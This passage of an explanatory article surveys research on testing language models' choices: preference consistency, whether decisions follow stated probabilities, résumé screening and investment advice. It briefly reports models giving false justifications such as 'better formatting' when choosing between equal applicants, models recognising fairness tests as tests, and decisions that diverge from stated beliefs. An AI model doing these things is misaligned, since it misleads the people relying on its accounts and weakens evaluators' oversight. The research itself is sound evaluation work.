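One such test is strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 80%. The condition requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two figures. In general, if $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, then

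$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

If each option had a fixed score and the model chose by the softmax formula, it would pick A over C about 90% of the time. If it picks A only 60% of the time, its majority choices still form a ranking, but its choice frequencies violate the condition. If it picks A only 40% of the time, its majority choices form a cycle.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this test to seven open-weight models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss-20b. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large to be chance, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. For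 example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time: A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B. It will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in two-thirds of runs. To look for such mixtures, they fitted the formula

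$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how often the model uses ranking $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of option $i$ in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of picking at random. The mixture usually predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. On the car dilemmas, describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices required the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B.

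A model can produce several different rankings because it is inconsistent about a fact, without having several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, although Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States.

The test also assumes that every option's score is equally noisy, which Mazeika and colleagues did not assume. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0, with a variance of 9 for the first and 0.1 for the others. By their formula, the model picks the first over the second 51% of the time, the second over the third 99% of the time, and the first over the third only 64% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the mean utilities give a single ranking. However, unequal noise cannot explain a true cycle like gpt-oss-20b's.

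Other evidence suggests that a mixture of rankings may not fit either. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse. None reasoned before answering. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity with the options in both orders. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 60% of the sets, but a mixture of rankings fitted only 22% of the sets.

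The mixture condition can be harder to meet because it restricts the exact probabilities. If a model picks A over B in 90% of runs and B over C in 90%, any mixture of rankings that matches those choices must put A above C at least 80% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time fails this condition, even though its majority choices still form a ranking. Chawla and colleagues showed that several rankings often predict choices better than one, though it's possible that neither description is quite right.

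When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to follow both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A tester who averages over both orders to remove position bias should therefore check whether the ranking also appears in the separate sets before attributing it to the model.

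Another approach is to improve one option and see whether the model becomes more likely to choose it. If a purchasing model prefers a printer with a two-year warranty to a rival, it should still prefer that printer with a three-year warranty. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and fixed statement, a model passed if it never became less likely to choose the ladder statement as that statement improved.

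The average pass rate was 59.5% across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. It ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which had only its initial training, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 41.3% to 58.6% and that of the small GPT-5.4 nano from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered the rate for the fully trained GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Model size did not reliably predict the pass rate, since GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Unclear ladders do not explain the failures, because models picked the better of two versions of the same statement 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly.

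The pass rate is hard to interpret because a model can fail by changing one answer out of 20, while a model that always rejects the ladder statement passes. Opus 4.6's choices hardly changed as the statements improved, so its high score may partly reflect firm preferences rather than sensitivity to the improvements. Models that fail may still be fairly predictable. Ajayi and colleagues found that a statement's position on its ladder helped to predict held-back choices for about 95% of ladders. Testers should report both the pass rate and how much the model's choices change between the bottom and top of a ladder.

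### Whether choices follow stated probabilities

A model's stated probabilities can be coherent with one another, and even accurate, without being the ones it acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test this by asking for a probability in one session and a decision on the same case in another. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the outcome, the decision should add no further information:

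$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{stated probability, decision}) = P(\text{ill} \mid \text{stated probability})$$

The sufficiency test checks whether a model's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them do have it, so the stated probability is accurate on average. In a separate session, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the same patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The illness rate is 50% in the first group and 17% in the second, so the diagnoses reflected information that was missing from the stated probability.

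The size of the failure is how much predictions improve when the forecaster also knows the decision. A forecaster who knows only the 30% figure has an average squared error of 0.21. If she also knows the decisions, she can predict 50% for one group and 17% for the other, which reduces the error by 13%, to about 0.18.

Yamin and colleagues ran the test on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The average improvement was 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout, which is not a reasoning model. The improvements for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are within the margin of error of zero, but a separate statistical test detected some missing information for every model in every task.

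A model can fail the sufficiency test without misreporting its beliefs. If it rounds both 27% and 33% to 30%, its decisions may still reflect the difference. Passing doesn't prove honesty either, because a model that makes decisions at random would pass. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check that decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. This held clearly in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task and failed clearly in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. A model that misreported its beliefs in a sophisticated way could still pass both tests.

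Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat every answer, including a stated probability, as a noisy measurement of one underlying belief. They asked for 16 judgments and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, their formula is

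$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $z$ is the belief, $\beta_j$ measures how sharply the decision responds to it, and $\alpha_j$ shifts the point at which the model switches to yes. They estimated $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions usually put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance above chance that came from using all the other answers.

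Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways. For example, a bet that gains 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when $2p > 1 - p$, which means the probability $p$ of the event is above one-third. An instruction to act when the probability is above 33% sets the same threshold, as does an instruction to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail.

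These results suggest why stronger models fail less. For a decision to match a stated probability, the model has to reach a similar estimate in both sessions, convert it into a number consistently, and apply the right decision rule. Weaker models' decisions respond only loosely to their beliefs, and the probability at which they act changes with the wording. Stronger models come closer to acting at a fixed probability. Neither study isolates the cause, and the difference between GPT-5's two reasoning settings is too small to show that reasoning is responsible.

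Reasoning can also make beliefs vary between sessions. Smolin and Wilder had DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B write several separate chains of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the chains. A probability from one session may therefore be a poor guide to a decision in another. If the deployed model will state a probability and then decide in the same session, the test should have it do the same.

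### Inferring the costs behind a decision

Decisions also reveal how a model weighs different mistakes. If it acts to minimise expected cost, it should diagnose a disease when

$$p \times c_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times c_{\text{false alarm}}$$

A model that starts diagnosing at a probability of 20% treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates such ratios for the same models and medical tasks, along with a penalty for declining to decide. All the models had difficulty describing the ratios that explained their decisions and adopting ratios specified in the prompt. The estimated ratios predicted the models' decisions substantially better than the ratios the models stated.

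A tester should therefore check whether a model's decisions match the costs it has been given. Suppose a company uses a model to screen payments and tells it that a missed fraud costs £1,000 and a false alarm costs £100. The model should block a payment when the probability of fraud is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it starts blocking only at 25%, it is acting as if a missed fraud cost three times as much as a false alarm, instead of ten times. Letting through a payment with a 15% chance of fraud has an expected cost of £150, compared with £85 for blocking it.

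## Testing models that screen job applicants

A company that screens applicants with a language model can test the model on that task by giving it résumés and recording which applicants it would advance. The test has to distinguish three failures. The model is inconsistent if its judgement of a résumé changes from run to run or with the résumé's place in the list. Its judgements of qualifications are invalid if it doesn't prefer the better-qualified applicant. It discriminates if an applicant's sex, ethnicity or other protected characteristic changes the result.

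A screener can pass one of these tests and fail another. In this invented example, applicants A and B come from different ethnic groups but have identical résumés, and the job requires SQL, a language for querying databases. Each screener scores each résumé twice on a 100-point scale.

| Screener | A's résumé | B's identical résumé | A's résumé without SQL | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 80, 80 | 80, 80 | Invalid judgement |
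| Y | 80, 80 | 72, 72 | 75, 75 | Discrimination |
| Z | 90, 70 | 70, 90 | 78, 58 | Inconsistency |

Screener X scores A and B equally but doesn't account for SQL, a required skill. Screener Y lowers A's score when SQL is missing, but still ranks A without SQL above B with SQL. Screener Z's average scores are sensible (80 for each applicant with SQL and 68 for the one without), but its scores vary between runs. An employer who runs it once may advance the applicant without SQL on an unusually high 78 and reject a qualified one on an unusually low 70.

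### Résumés with a known order

Past hiring decisions make a poor answer key, because recruiters may have chosen badly or unfairly. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, instead built pairs of résumés whose correct order follows from their construction. They took 186 job descriptions, listed the required and preferred qualifications, and had a language model write a résumé that met exactly the required ones. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. If $R(c)$ is the set of job-relevant qualifications on résumé $c$, a valid screener must satisfy two conditions:

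$$R(c) \supset R(c') \Rightarrow c \succ c', \qquad R(c) = R(c') \Rightarrow c \sim c'$$

A model should rank a résumé above another if it lists all the same qualifications and at least one more, and should rank two résumés equally if their qualifications are the same. These conditions don't determine how the model should rank an applicant who knows SQL but not Docker, a tool for packaging software, against one who knows Docker but not SQL.

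Castleman and colleagues tested nine models and let them decline to choose. The table shows how often six of them picked the stronger résumé. Each range covers résumés written by two different models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
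| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4 has an optional reasoning mode, and the other three are not reasoning models. The first column matters most for competitive jobs, where many applicants differ only slightly.

A tester should count abstentions separately from wrong choices, because an employer can send abstentions to a recruiter, but a wrong choice may go unnoticed. For software engineering jobs, the two Llama models picked the stronger résumé at similar rates, 74% for the small model and 72% for the large one. But the small model picked the weaker résumé in 14% of pairs and the large one in only 2%, because the large one usually abstained when it didn't pick the stronger résumé.

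Pairs of equally qualified applicants test whether a model declines to choose when neither applicant is stronger. Castleman and colleagues made such pairs by rewording one résumé and adding signals of race and gender. For software engineering jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined to choose in 95% of these pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Some models acknowledged that the applicants were equal but still chose one, giving false reasons such as "better formatting".

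In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five models from 2026 ranked sets of four applicants and always declared a tie when the résumés differed only in the name, a hobby or the neighbourhood. These ties show that the models recognised identical text, but they show little about how the models treat such details when applicants differ in other ways. Rewording the résumés makes the test harder.

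Constructed résumé pairs probably overstate how well the models choose. On real résumés from an online forum, edited in the same way, the models that Castleman and colleagues tested picked the stronger one 9 percentage points less often on average than on constructed pairs. People who know the job also need to check the intended order of each pair. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked 15 experts to compare similar pairs, and about 80% of their judgements matched the intended order.

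### Both orders

Roy and colleagues built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and tested four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They set the temperature to 0 but do not say how much the models reasoned. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron chose it 58% more often and DeepSeek 45% more often, and both picked it less than half the time when it came first. The models could also declare a tie, so in some of these cases they may have done that rather than choose the weaker applicant. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it was listed last.

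Vohra and Ravikiran instead found an advantage for the applicant listed first. Their models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 and mostly ran with reasoning off, ranked the first-listed of four applicants 0.11 places higher on average. The two studies used different models and résumés. Roy and colleagues paired résumés of similar quality, where position usually matters most, while Vohra and Ravikiran mixed strong and weak applicants. A tester therefore can't assume the direction or size of the effect.

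Suppose a model picks the stronger of two résumés in 40 of 100 runs when that résumé is listed first and in 90 of 100 when it is listed second. A test that always lists it second would measure 90% accuracy, but the average over both orders is 65%. The position correction used for portfolios also works here. Tests with longer lists should also check whether adding a weak applicant changes how the model ranks the others, which would violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

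### Scores and shortlists

The answer format affects which faults a test can detect. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé for each job and asked for a yes-or-no shortlist decision, a rating from 1 to 5 and a score from 0 to 100. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the average judgement across repeated calls fell after the qualifications were removed.

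| Model | Shortlist decision | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The scores look best partly because any drop counts, however small. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, yet it shortlisted both versions every time. A score cutoff of 53 best reproduced MiniMax's shortlist decisions, compared with 73 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. An employer who set a cutoff of 70 would therefore reject the applicant with the weaker résumé, whom MiniMax would shortlist. Rejection is the better decision here, since the job required the missing qualifications.

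Asking a model about each qualification separately can help show whether it misread the résumé. When asked whether each qualification was present, MiniMax noticed only 26% of the removals, while DeepSeek noticed 87%. MiniMax's lenient shortlists may therefore result from misreading résumés as well as from a low standard.

The procedure around the model also affects which applicants pass. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) compared two ways of screening 191 borderline applications with GPT-5.5. In one, a single call found the relevant evidence and scored the application. In the other, an agent for the employer and an agent for the applicant exchanged messages before a fixed rule decided. Gao and Jiang adjusted the single-call cutoff so that both procedures passed the same total number over three runs. The single call passed 43 applicants in all three runs and the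 two-agent procedure passed 36 in all three, but only 24 applicants were in both groups.

The pass-or-fail result changed between runs for 15 applicants with the single call and 28 with the two agents. Claude Opus 4.7 showed similar disagreement between procedures. The applications had no known correct order, so the experiment doesn't show which procedure chose better. But it shows that an employer can't assume an audit of one procedure applies to another just because both advance the same number of people.

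### Favouring résumés the model wrote

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, which may give an advantage to those who use the same model as the employer. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such tools were common. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose between that summary and the original. None of the models was a reasoning model.

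A model might choose its own summary simply because it is better written. Xu and colleagues controlled for this in several ways:

- Both summaries described the same person, and the evaluating model saw nothing else.
- The prompt limited the new summaries to the typical length of the originals.
- A regression adjusted for vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé.
- Human judges compared a sample of the pairs without knowing who had written which.

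The self-preference score is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the model picks its own summary after the adjustment. The larger models scored between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o's score of 82% means that it would pick its own summary over the person's about 91% of the time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B also tended to choose their own summaries when the human judges preferred the person's.

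The preference was weaker and less consistent when both summaries came from language models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by only 12 points, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. Much of the measured self-preference may therefore be a preference for machine-written prose in general. A tester can distinguish the two preferences by including three versions of each résumé, one written by a person, one by the screening model and one by another model.

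Either kind of preference puts people who write their own résumés at a disadvantage. In simulations for 24 occupations, five summaries written by people and the model's versions of those summaries competed for four places on a shortlist. The model's versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text reduced the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. A majority vote among GPT-4o and two very small models reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30%. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have reduced it to 41%, so the vote may work largely by making the choice more random. An employer who adopts the vote should repeat the test with pairs whose correct order is known.

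### Names, gender and ethnicity

The usual way to test for hiring discrimination is to send the same résumé under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications, one under a name common among Black Americans and one under a name common among White Americans. The models answered yes or no to each application separately, with reasoning turned off. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in advancement rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large US employers.

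None of the thirteen later models favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, with the largest gap (3.0 points) in Llama 3.1 8B, though two of these nine results are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap by race or gender. GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, so the evidence for a reversal between generations depends heavily on it.

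Other studies also find small, reversed or absent gaps:

- In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that four of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored women significantly higher than men with the same résumé.
- When Castleman and colleagues forced a choice between equally qualified applicants, models tended to pick White men least often, but GPT-5 showed almost no difference.
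- Roy and colleagues found no significant effect of Indian caste surnames. With names common among US ethnic groups, they found significant gaps in Nemotron but not in the other three models.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no effect of names that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. To check whether their analysis could detect an effect, they added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not distinguish a gap of 0.10 places from zero. For hiring, they collected more rankings, which ruled out a name-based penalty of more than about 0.05 places.

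When asked what a request was for, the models described sets of identical résumés as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used sets of résumés that differed in quality, with each ethnic group appearing equally often at each quality level. One of their follow-up tests lacked this balance and seemed to show a penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants. The penalty shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

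A model can treat groups almost equally on average and still apply different standards to them. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score every combination of 10,800 freelancer profiles and 16 projects and briefly explain each score. Too little experience lowered an applicant's score by 2.25 points out of 10, while female and Arabic names had average effects of almost zero. But the model penalised Arabic-named men more for a weak reputation on the platform and less for inexperience, though both differences were under 0.1 points. Demographic details mattered more when the model ranked profiles side by side, so the results of a score audit may not apply to rankings.

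A gap between two scores for the same résumé may reflect inconsistency rather than discrimination. GPT-OSS scored one résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, names from different caste categories, but Roy and colleagues found no overall caste effect. A tester should repeat the calls and use many names from each group before attributing such a gap to discrimination.

### What the law requires

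Employers can also compare outcomes for real applicants using the impact ratio, which is the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports this ratio for about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs, with names removed. GPT-4o, told to reason step by step, gave high scores to 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates, a ratio of 0.77 (margin of error 0.07). The study did not match the groups' qualifications, so the ratio alone can't establish discrimination. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own screening product had a ratio of 0.96.

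New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, as Gao and colleagues note. The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring. The United States has no comprehensive national AI law, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), but existing discrimination law applies. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. California's regulators are increasing their scrutiny of these tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

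*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role. If a screener advances 60% of one group and 40% of another for office jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs, the ratio of the two groups' company-wide selection rates can be 1. A screener that chose applicants at random would also tend to pass, so employers need the tests of validity and consistency even if the law doesn't require them.

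## Testing models that give investment advice

Investment advice has no single correct answer, because two competent advisers can recommend different portfolios to the same client. A tester can still check whether the advice changes with the right facts, in the right direction and by a reasonable amount. The main facts are the client's tolerance for risk, when she will need the money, her wealth, her income and what she already owns.

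### The textbook share in stocks

In 1969, the economist Robert Merton derived a rule for how much of her wealth an investor should put into a risky asset such as a stock fund. A simplified version starts with the value to the client of holding a fraction $w$ in stocks and the rest in a safe account:

$$V(w) = r + w(\mu - r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2 w^2$$

Here $r$ is the safe return, $\mu$ is the expected return on stocks, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ is the client's risk aversion. $V$ is the certain return that she would find equally good. It is highest when

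$$w^* = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

Suppose stocks return 7% on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and the safe account pays 2%. A client with a risk aversion ($\gamma$) of 2.5 would give up about 1.25% of her wealth to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses 10% of it. She should hold 0.05/(2.5 × 0.04), or 50%, in stocks. A client with a $\gamma$ of 5 should hold 25%. The model should base its advice on the client's $\gamma$, not on the risk aversion it shows when it has no client.

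In this simple version, the share doesn't depend on wealth or horizon, but it applies to total wealth, which includes future earnings. Suppose the client with a $\gamma$ of 5 is 35, has £50,000 in savings, and expects secure future earnings worth £150,000 today. Her total wealth is £200,000, and a quarter of that is £50,000, so she should put all her savings into stocks. If she retires with £200,000 in savings and no further earnings, she should put only a quarter of her savings into stocks. If her pension already holds £20,000 of stocks, she needs only £30,000 more in either case.

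### The investor a model imagines by default

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three non-reasoning models the questionnaire the broker Charles Schwab uses to classify clients. Each model answered as an individual investor 100 times, and then again with one detail added to the prompt. The table shows average risk tolerance scores. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risk.

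| Investor described in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
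| Professional experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |

All three models adjusted to the details about the investor. Gemini and Llama were at least as cautious when the investor had low wealth as when the prompt called the investor "risk averse". Part of the effect of experience is automatic, because one question is about how much the investor knows about investing. A detail could also change an answer the prompt left open. For example, Gemini gave risk-seeking investors a shorter horizon than risk-averse ones, while GPT-4o gave the risk-seeking investors a longer horizon.

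These models acted as investors, but advice can also depend on the model. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment with Korean participants. Given identical information, GPT-4 Turbo recommended more aggressive portfolios than GPT-4o, though neither is a reasoning model.

### Changing one fact at a time

To find out which facts an adviser model uses, a tester can write a client profile, change one fact in it, and compare the model's recommendations for the two versions. If the tester changes the client's pension to be entirely in stocks and the model still recommends the same share in stocks, the model isn't using her existing holdings.

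When a tester changes one detail about a client, the result can depend on the rest of the client's profile. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) described 100 households to seven models and varied the client's willingness to take risk from 0 to 10. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to anyone, so a tester who changed only the age of such a client would conclude that these models ignore age. At 10, the seven models recommended an average of 85% in stocks to clients under 40 and 55% to those aged 60 and over.

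Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, avoided this problem by varying all the facts at once. They generated 1,000 artificial clients whose characteristics were almost uncorrelated, so that the effect of each could be separated from the others. GPT-4o, which does not reason, and three sizes of GPT-5.4, which can, built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then trained a simpler statistical model to predict the portfolios from the clients' characteristics, and calculated the share $s_j$ of its predictive weight that fell on each characteristic $j$. Their concentration index is

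$$FC = \sum_j s_j^2$$

The index equals 1 if a single characteristic has all the weight. For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks it was 0.78, about the value it would have if one characteristic had 88% of the weight. The simpler model explained 88% of the variation in that allocation, so the index describes GPT-4o's choices fairly well.

In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight. Age and investment horizon carried far less, and income carried almost none. The full-size GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly.

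Ross and Lo argue that this pattern is unsuitable whatever the right portfolio is, because the legal standards for advice require attention to the client's full circumstances. But we should expect some concentration. Merton's rule makes the share in stocks inversely proportional to risk aversion, so for clients with no future earnings or other holdings, a perfect adviser would have an index of 1. The weights also depend on how widely the tester varies each fact. The tester should therefore apply the same analysis to a benchmark rule that includes future earnings and compare the rule's index with the model's.

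Ross and Lo also required the models to search the web before advising. All four models then diversified more, but the three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios. Two other LLMs judged the explanations and rarely found that searching had made the full-size GPT-5.4's reasoning less relevant to the client. A tester who read only the explanations would have missed that the portfolios had become less tailored to each client.

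### When the client changes her answer

Relying heavily on clients' stated risk tolerance is a particular problem if they don't state it consistently. Bakshi and colleagues used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 to choose one of four answers describing how much financial risk they were willing to take. Of 3,712 respondents, 41% chose a different answer the second time.

For 800 of these households, Bakshi and colleagues wrote two profiles that differed only in that answer and asked each model what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. The models, which included reasoning models, ran at their providers' default settings.

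| Model | Average change in advice, all households | Average change where the answer changed | Same prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

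The models gave nearly the same advice when given the same prompt twice, so a standard consistency test would have found little wrong. The advice changed about twice as much for clients under 40 as for those aged 60 and over.

Some respondents may really have become more cautious, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. However, advice moved by a similar 11 to 18 points in a second sample, whose members rated their willingness to take risk twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

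Advice should respond to the client's answer, but an unreliable answer deserves less weight. Bakshi and colleagues calculated how much less from two figures. One is the correlation $\rho$ between people's first and second answers, which was 0.47. The other is the share $R^2$ of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other facts predict, which was 0.21. If the rest of the variation between the two answers is noise, the best estimate of the client's true attitude moves by this fraction of any change in her answer:

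$$\lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2} = \frac{0.47 - 0.21}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.33$$

If a client's other facts suggest level 2 and she answers 3, an adviser should treat her as about a 2.33. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. This calculation assumes a model shows its undiscounted response when the prompt says such answers are very reliable. The excess would be smaller if the answers are more reliable than the survey suggests. At a correlation of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard, and the other six models' advice would move 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as it should.

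Telling the models that the answer was unreliable made most models' advice steadier, but it also raised the share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all risk. Asking the client about the answer worked much better. In a scripted test, changing the answer by one level moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. The advice moved by only 1.9 points when the adviser asked about the change and the client replied that she had picked the wrong statement. If she replied that the change was deliberate, the advice moved at least as far as it had without the question. Real clients will give less clear replies, and a deployed model would have to detect the discrepancy and ask about it unprompted.

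### A lifetime of advice

Advice that looks sensible in one year can add up to a poor plan over a lifetime. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated people who follow a model's advice every year from age 22 until they die, by age 90 at the latest. The simulations used GPT-5.2 with low reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

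They first had 1,000 American adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. Each simulated year then had four steps:

1. The program picked a request from someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in it with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words.
3. GPT-5 Mini converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and put into each type of asset.
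4. The program drew that year's investment returns and changes in pay or employment, which determined the person's finances for the next year.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with what the respondents reported doing and with the best plan in a life-cycle model. In such a model, a person chooses how much to spend and invest each year to get the highest expected utility over her lifetime. She saves while her earnings are high, draws on her savings in retirement or after losing a job, and usually holds fewer stocks as her remaining earnings shrink.

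On the main points, the advice would have brought most respondents closer to this plan. Nearly everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and nearly everyone held stocks, mostly through diversified funds. The recommended share in stocks averaged around 65% and fell after about age 45.

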